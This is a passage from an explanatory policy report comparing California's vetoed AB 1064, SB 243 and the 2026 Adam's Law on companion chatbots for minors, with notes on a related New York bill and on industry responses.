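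CCIA also wrote that the bill restricted a "developer", which it said included a "deployer". The final bill used neither word and applied only to operators. Both terms came from the May text, which CCIA had criticised on similar grounds in August.

CCIA made a more serious mistake about the bill's age rule. It wrote that some children would foreseeably pose as adults, and that this possibility alone would keep developers from releasing chatbots without intrusive age checks. In the final bill, "foreseeably" described what the chatbot could do, not who might use it. The age rule depended on what the operator knew or, from 2027, had reasonably determined, so a child posing as an adult would not by itself have made the operator liable. CCIA's privacy concern still had some merit, because the 2027 rule would have required operators to assess adults' ages too.

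The letter's largest figures have no basis in the bill's text either. CCIA estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. It reached this range by applying forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy, from 1 to 15 per cent, to state revenue of about $266 billion. The estimate assumes that a bill about children's access to companion chatbots would cause the state to miss most of AI's economic benefit.

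These errors do not invalidate the opponents' whole case. The coalition letter in *Governor's Veto* correctly quoted the final bill's operative wording and made the argument about excluding minors that Newsom later adopted.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom began his veto message by agreeing with the bill's aims. He wrote that chatbots should operate responsibly, especially for minors, and that society had a duty to respond to "a handful of disturbing instances" of dangerous conversations. Later in the message, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent".

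Newsom then presented SB 243 as his response. He listed its suicide protocols, reports, disclosures and break reminders, and wrote that it required operators to prevent chatbots from "producing sexually explicit material". His office had helped shape that law. Lima-Strong, citing two unnamed people, reported that the office was consulted on the final amendments, and Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, said he had worked closely with it.

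Newsom then gave his main objection. AB 1064's restrictions were so broad, he wrote, that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. This was a cautious prediction about how companies would react. He did not identify the clause that would cause the ban or explain why companies could not adapt their products. Three sentences later he dropped this caution and wrote that California could not prepare young people for a future with AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

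Newsom wanted to avoid a ban because, he wrote, adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation. That is a good argument for access to general-purpose chatbots, some of which the bill covered. It does not explain why a child needs an artificial romantic partner, or why a chatbot without memory would be inadequate for a lesson on misinformation.

Newsom ended by promising to work with legislators on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. He did not mention the First Amendment, private lawsuits or the sycophancy clause, so legislators had little guidance on what to change.

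### Reactions, and no attempt at an override

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with Big Tech over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). She told Axios that she was open to talks about a better-balanced bill. Steyer, of Common Sense Media, blamed pressure from the technology lobby and promised to try again in 2026. His colleague Danny Weiss said the group first needed to understand Newsom's concerns, since the bill had "placed very strict limits". Newsom's office did not answer Axios's request for comment.

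TechNet thanked Newsom and said the bill had threatened learning tools, crisis services and "potentially life-saving medical treatments". The clause on unsupervised therapy could have affected mental health chatbots for teenagers, but the bill did not otherwise regulate medical treatment.

Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but nobody forced an override vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2026) records that the Assembly struck the veto from its file in January by unanimous consent, along with 73 other vetoes. Bauer-Kahan had answered the roll call that morning.

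Veto overrides are rare in California, where the last one was in 1979. Dan Schnur, a politics professor, told CalMatters in 2024 that a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted for the override.

### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to do three things for users of any age:

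- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors

An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. It must remind the child to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The average user of Character.AI's app in 2024 spent 93 minutes a day on it, too little to reach the first required reminder.

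Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Private lawsuits are the only enforcement method SB 243 creates, though it leaves other laws in force.

Under SB 243, an operator with a suicide protocol can offer children a chatbot that would fail AB 1064's test. The law has no rules against chatbots that encourage drug use or disordered eating, offer unsupervised therapy, or flatter a child at the expense of safety. Its protections for minors also apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, while AB 1064 would have imposed a stricter rule from 2027. Newsom reduced that weakness by signing AB 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to send users' age brackets to app developers from 2027.

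### Why Common Sense Media withdrew its support

Common Sense Media (2025) had endorsed SB 243 when Padilla introduced it in February, praising its limits on techniques that keep children engaged. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill in July still restricted unpredictable rewards, which can make a product habit-forming, and required regular independent audits with published summaries. The final law included neither provision. The September amendments also exempted some video game characters and smart speakers, and delayed parts of the law.

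Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the state's paediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 days before the final votes. Common Sense Media's Steyer called AB 1064 "the bill that matters". Tech Oversight warned Padilla in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025) that the amended SB 243 could give parents "a false sense of protection". The paediatricians made a similar argument and asked legislators to restore the audits.

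TechNet wrote in 2026 that legislators removed the audits after companies explained the costs and the risk to confidential information. Padilla defended the compromise by arguing that a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law.

### Whether SB 243 covers erotic role-play

SB 243's clause on sexual content applies when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from generating images or other visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct, and from "directly stating" that the minor should engage in such conduct. The statute uses the definition of that conduct in federal child exploitation law, which the law firm ZwillGen summarises as covering sexual intercourse, masturbation, sexual abuse and explicit display of the genitals.

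Erotic role-play by text or voice produces no visual material, so it would fall under SB 243 only if the chatbot directly stated that the child should do something sexual. Narrating a sexual scene between fictional characters would probably not qualify, even if the child played one of them. Instructions within the story are harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether the chatbot was addressing the child or the character.

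Official descriptions of the law were inconsistent on this point. Senator Steve Padilla's office said the law would prevent chatbots from "exposing minors to sexual content", and Newsom's veto message referred to sexually explicit "material". *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), issued on the day of the veto, referred more accurately to sexually explicit "images".

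AB 1064 would have covered erotic conversation in any form. The sexual exchanges alleged in the *Garcia* case took place largely in text, so SB 243's sexual-content clause would not have covered most of them even if the company had known the boy's age. Families could still sue over such conversations under product liability law, as Megan Garcia did, but only after the harm had occurred.

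## What California enacted in 2026, compared with the vetoed bill

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed the bill he had promised, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It lets companies offer companion chatbots to children under detailed rules on design, time limits and content, whereas AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that didn't pass its test.

### From a ballot measure to a statute

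The first attempt to replace AB 1064 was a ballot measure that would have put chatbot rules to California's voters instead of the Legislature. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine case, proposed it together early in 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the measure covered age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age), risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement.

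A coalition of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups objected in an open letter on 18 March, titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, also criticised the measure's contents, writing that it had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) records that the two partners had paused the campaign by late April but kept its committee open.

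Legislators took up the measure's framework in two parallel bills. Padilla, who authored SB 243, carried SB 1119 in the Senate, while Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried AB 2023 in the Assembly. Common Sense Media backed both. On 30 August the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*), and SB 1119 went ahead alone. The final votes were 64 to 4 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Adam Raine's parents supported the bill.

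OpenAI did as well. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that the company had negotiated with the bill's three authors, sometimes heatedly, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had also taken part. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and be too expensive to comply with.

### What industry and child advocates won

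Trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but their tone was milder than in 2025. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition it led, called AB 2023 "an important step in the right direction" and preferred legislation to ballot measures. The coalition objected mainly to annual risk assessments, punitive damages and vague terms such as "excessively sycophantic". TechNet complained that the bill duplicated parts of SB 243 and revived the audits that legislators had removed from that earlier bill. It also argued that fixed time limits made no sense for a 17-year-old using a general-purpose chatbot for school work.

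Other groups wanted a stronger bill. The teachers' union CFT asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted it to include parts of a New York bill that built on AB 1064. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too.

Legislators amended SB 1119 on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, and both sides gained something. Companies will have to assess risks before each new or substantially modified release, instead of every year, and commission audits every two years. The final text no longer lists punitive damages, and it deletes SB 243's separate duties towards minors, which ends most of the duplication between the two laws. One August version also imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor,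 but the official summaries collected by CalMatters show that the final version dropped it.

Child advocates got clauses on romance, emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship, but not a ban on simulated friendship. The version before the committee in July had no clause on romance.

### Who has to comply

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a system qualifies if it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs.

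Every operator must either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. For apps, operators will mostly rely on the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends under AB 1043. If that signal cannot establish the user's age, as may happen in a web browser, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. AB 1064 would have applied the same standard from 2027. Eichen and Leong note that the Attorney General's proposed regulations accept facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of age.

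An operator that excludes children must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can sue if it fails, but it has few other duties. Forlini's claim that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18 is therefore too broad.

### What the law requires for children

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must do the following, among other things:

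- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them
- refer children at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service and, if the threat is credible and imminent, either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline
- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day
- switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default
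- take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change the default settings. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, so a child who reaches it can continue on another company's app.

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen stored conversations if the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The statute also appears to let operators leave full memory on for this age group if they have effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening. For younger children, the default resembles the memory-free version that companies could have offered to avoid AB 1064.

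Operators must complete their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405. The dates and the exemption are the same in both.

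The 2026 law's list of outputs covers most of AB 1064's subjects, including self-harm, drugs, disordered eating and discouraging a child from seeking help. It adds claims that the chatbot is conscious or human, requests for gifts, and encouragement to hide chatbot use from parents. Its flattery clause is much narrower than AB 1064's. The clause covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and does not mention factual accuracy, so it would still let a chatbot tell a seven-year-old that Santa Claus is real.

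The largest change is in the legal test. A company that knew of rare but persistent failures would have struggled to meet AB 1064's test, but it can comply with Adam's Law by taking reasonable measures to prevent them. Adam's Law does not say how much prevention is reasonable. The required risk assessments will give prosecutors some evidence, because a company that documented a problem and did little about it would be hard to defend.

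### The three texts compared

The column for SB 243 describes the law as Newsom signed it in 2025, before Adam's Law removed its duties towards minors.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains personal dialogue | Humanlike and capable of meeting a user's social needs | Same as SB 243 |
| Legal test | Not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Set duties; reasonable measures against some sexual content | Set duties; reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output |
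| Sexual content | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Sexually explicit images, or directly telling a minor to engage in such conduct | Obscene matter and sexual abuse material |
| Romantic content | Not covered | Not covered | Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Age rule | Actual knowledge; from 2027, a child unless reasonably determined otherwise | Operator knows the user is a minor | Determine age or protect all users |
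| Public penalties | $25,000 per violation | None in the statute | Per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Private suits | Harmed children; actual and punitive damages | Anyone injured; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Harmed children; actual damages |

Adam's Law has lower penalties than AB 1064 but specifies that they are counted per child, which AB 1064 left unclear. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, and an intentional one up to $150 million. Under AB 1064, a per-child count would have led to a $250 million penalty. The new law also lets district attorneys and some other public prosecutors seek penalties, whereas AB 1064 would have given that power only to the Attorney General.

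Private suits are harder to bring. A child claiming emotional harm must show "serious emotional distress", and a financial loss must exceed $1,000. SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 does not apply to violations of the new child-safety rules.

### Whether "obscene matter" covers erotic conversation

The main clause on sexual content in Adam's Law concerns "engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user". It defines obscene matter by section 311 of California's Penal Code, which follows the Supreme Court's obscenity test. Material is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

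This definition includes written material, so the clause can cover text that SB 243 does not. It is still narrower than AB 1064's "erotic or sexually explicit". A sexual scene can be explicit without being patently offensive under the legal test, and a mildly erotic one would rarely qualify. A court would also have to decide whether "taken as a whole" applies to a single reply, one scene or months of conversation.

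Legislators could have used section 313 of the same code, on material harmful to minors, which fits more closely because its test includes whether the material has serious value for minors in particular. The other half of the clause is also unclear. The statute defines "child sexual abuse material", but the clause omits the word "child", so the definition may not apply.

A separate clause, on "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", covers much of what this leaves out, because most erotic role-play between a teenager and a chatbot character involves such interest. The clause is less likely to apply if the sex is impersonal, or if the chatbot narrates a scene between two fictional characters. The legislators who wrote the bill described this part of the law as covering "romantic roleplaying", which is broader than the enacted wording.

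### A 15-year-old and an erotic role-play

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a companion app that remembers past conversations and asks unprompted questions about feelings. One of its characters, presented as a romantic partner, engages in erotic role-play with the user by text. The character sends no images and never tells the user to do anything sexual outside the story.

AB 1064 would have applied most directly, because the app meets its definition and the bill lists erotic interactions. The operator would have violated the bill by making the app available once such role-play was foreseeable, if it knew the user was a minor or, from 2027, had not reasonably determined that the user was an adult. The Attorney General could have sued at once, and the family could have sued if the user had suffered actual harm.

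SB 243 would probably not cover the role-play even if the operator knew the user was 15, because the exchange is all text and contains no direct instruction to the child. The operator would have to remind the user to take breaks, but it could let the story continue.

Under the main provisions of Adam's Law, the operator should receive a signal that the user is in the 13-to-15 age bracket. The romance clause would then apply to the character, whether or not the text was obscene. An operator that marketed romantic partners to teenagers would have little defence. An operator that had trained its model to refuse romance with minors, tested it and fixed known failures might have taken reasonable measures despite this conversation. If the operator had not taken reasonable measures, prosecutors could seek penalties, and the family could sue for actual damages if the user had suffered serious emotional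 distress.

The result changes if the app bans children and a child got in using a phone set up with an adult's age, so that the operator received a signal that the user was an adult. The rules on romance and obscenity apply only to operators that allow children, and families can sue only over those rules, the crisis protocol and the other safeguards for child users. Prosecutors could still bring a case if the operator had failed to determine ages properly, but the family would probably have to rely on product liability law.

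### A six-month gap in 2027

On 1 January 2027, Adam's Law takes effect and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the one on sexual content. The sections that replace them do not take effect until 1 July, so from January to June neither statute will have a rule in force on sexual content for children. The requirement to determine users' ages or protect everyone also takes effect in January, but most of the protections it refers to will not be in force until July.

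SB 300, another Padilla bill, would have kept SB 243's duties and strengthened its clause on sexual content by covering text and removing the words "reasonable measures". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), industry objected that a company could then be liable for a single failure, whatever precautions it had taken. Committee staff replied that, if so, this raised significant questions about whether the products were safe for minors. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, as GovBuddy's *SB 300* shows. SB 300 therefore does not close the gap, though legislators could still do so with an urgency bill early in 2027.

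The practical loss may be small, because SB 243's suicide protocol and its general notice that a chatbot is not human remain in force, and the deleted clause on sexual content did not cover most text. Companies preparing for July have little reason to remove break reminders in January, though doing so would not violate either law.

### AB 1064's influence in New York

The New York bill that child advocates cited, S 9051/A 10379, passed the state Senate in early June 2026 and the Assembly unanimously on 5 June, later the same week, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill builds on AB 1064's language. It would ban chatbots that promote self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse to minors, simulate human relationships with them, or encourage them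 to keep secrets, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). The bill would also require age assurance.

AB 1064 had borrowed its definition of a companion chatbot from an earlier New York law. In July 2026, the California committee suggested aligning SB 1119 with the new New York bill to address requests for a ban on simulated intimacy, and legislators added the romance clause the following month. The timing suggests that some of AB 1064's approach returned to California through New York, although Adam's Law credited AB 1064 directly for the list of outputs.

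Steyer, of Common Sense Media, called the New York bill "a model for other states to follow", according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) asked Governor Kathy Hochul on 1 July to veto it.

### What companies changed without the bill

On 29 October 2025, 16 days after the veto, Character.AI announced its ban on users under 18. The ban followed several lawsuits, and there is no evidence that the veto or the bill caused it. Meta chose to keep teenagers as users and, four days after the veto, set out plans for parental controls on its chatbots, including limits on time, sensitive topics and which characters teenagers could use.

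In September 2025, while AB 1064 was still before the Legislature, OpenAI announced parental controls that let parents switch off ChatGPT's memory and get a notification if it detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Two days after the veto, CNBC reported that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. That plan made reliable age checks more important, because teenagers also use ChatGPT.

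### Possible challenges to Adam's Law

No lawsuit against Adam's Law appears to have been reported by early December 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is challenging a different California law, which requires mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's argument that the First Amendment prevents a state from forcing services to speak for the government. Companies could make the same argument against the notices that Adam's Law requires, but it would have little bearing on time limits or memory settings. If a court struck down one provision, the law's severability clause would preserve any others that could work without it.

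Congress could also override the law. In 2025 some congressional Republicans and the Trump White House sought a moratorium on state AI regulation, and Forlini reports that OpenAI appeared to favour the idea at the time. By September 2026, an OpenAI vice president was predicting that Adam's Law would "set the standard for AI youth safety".
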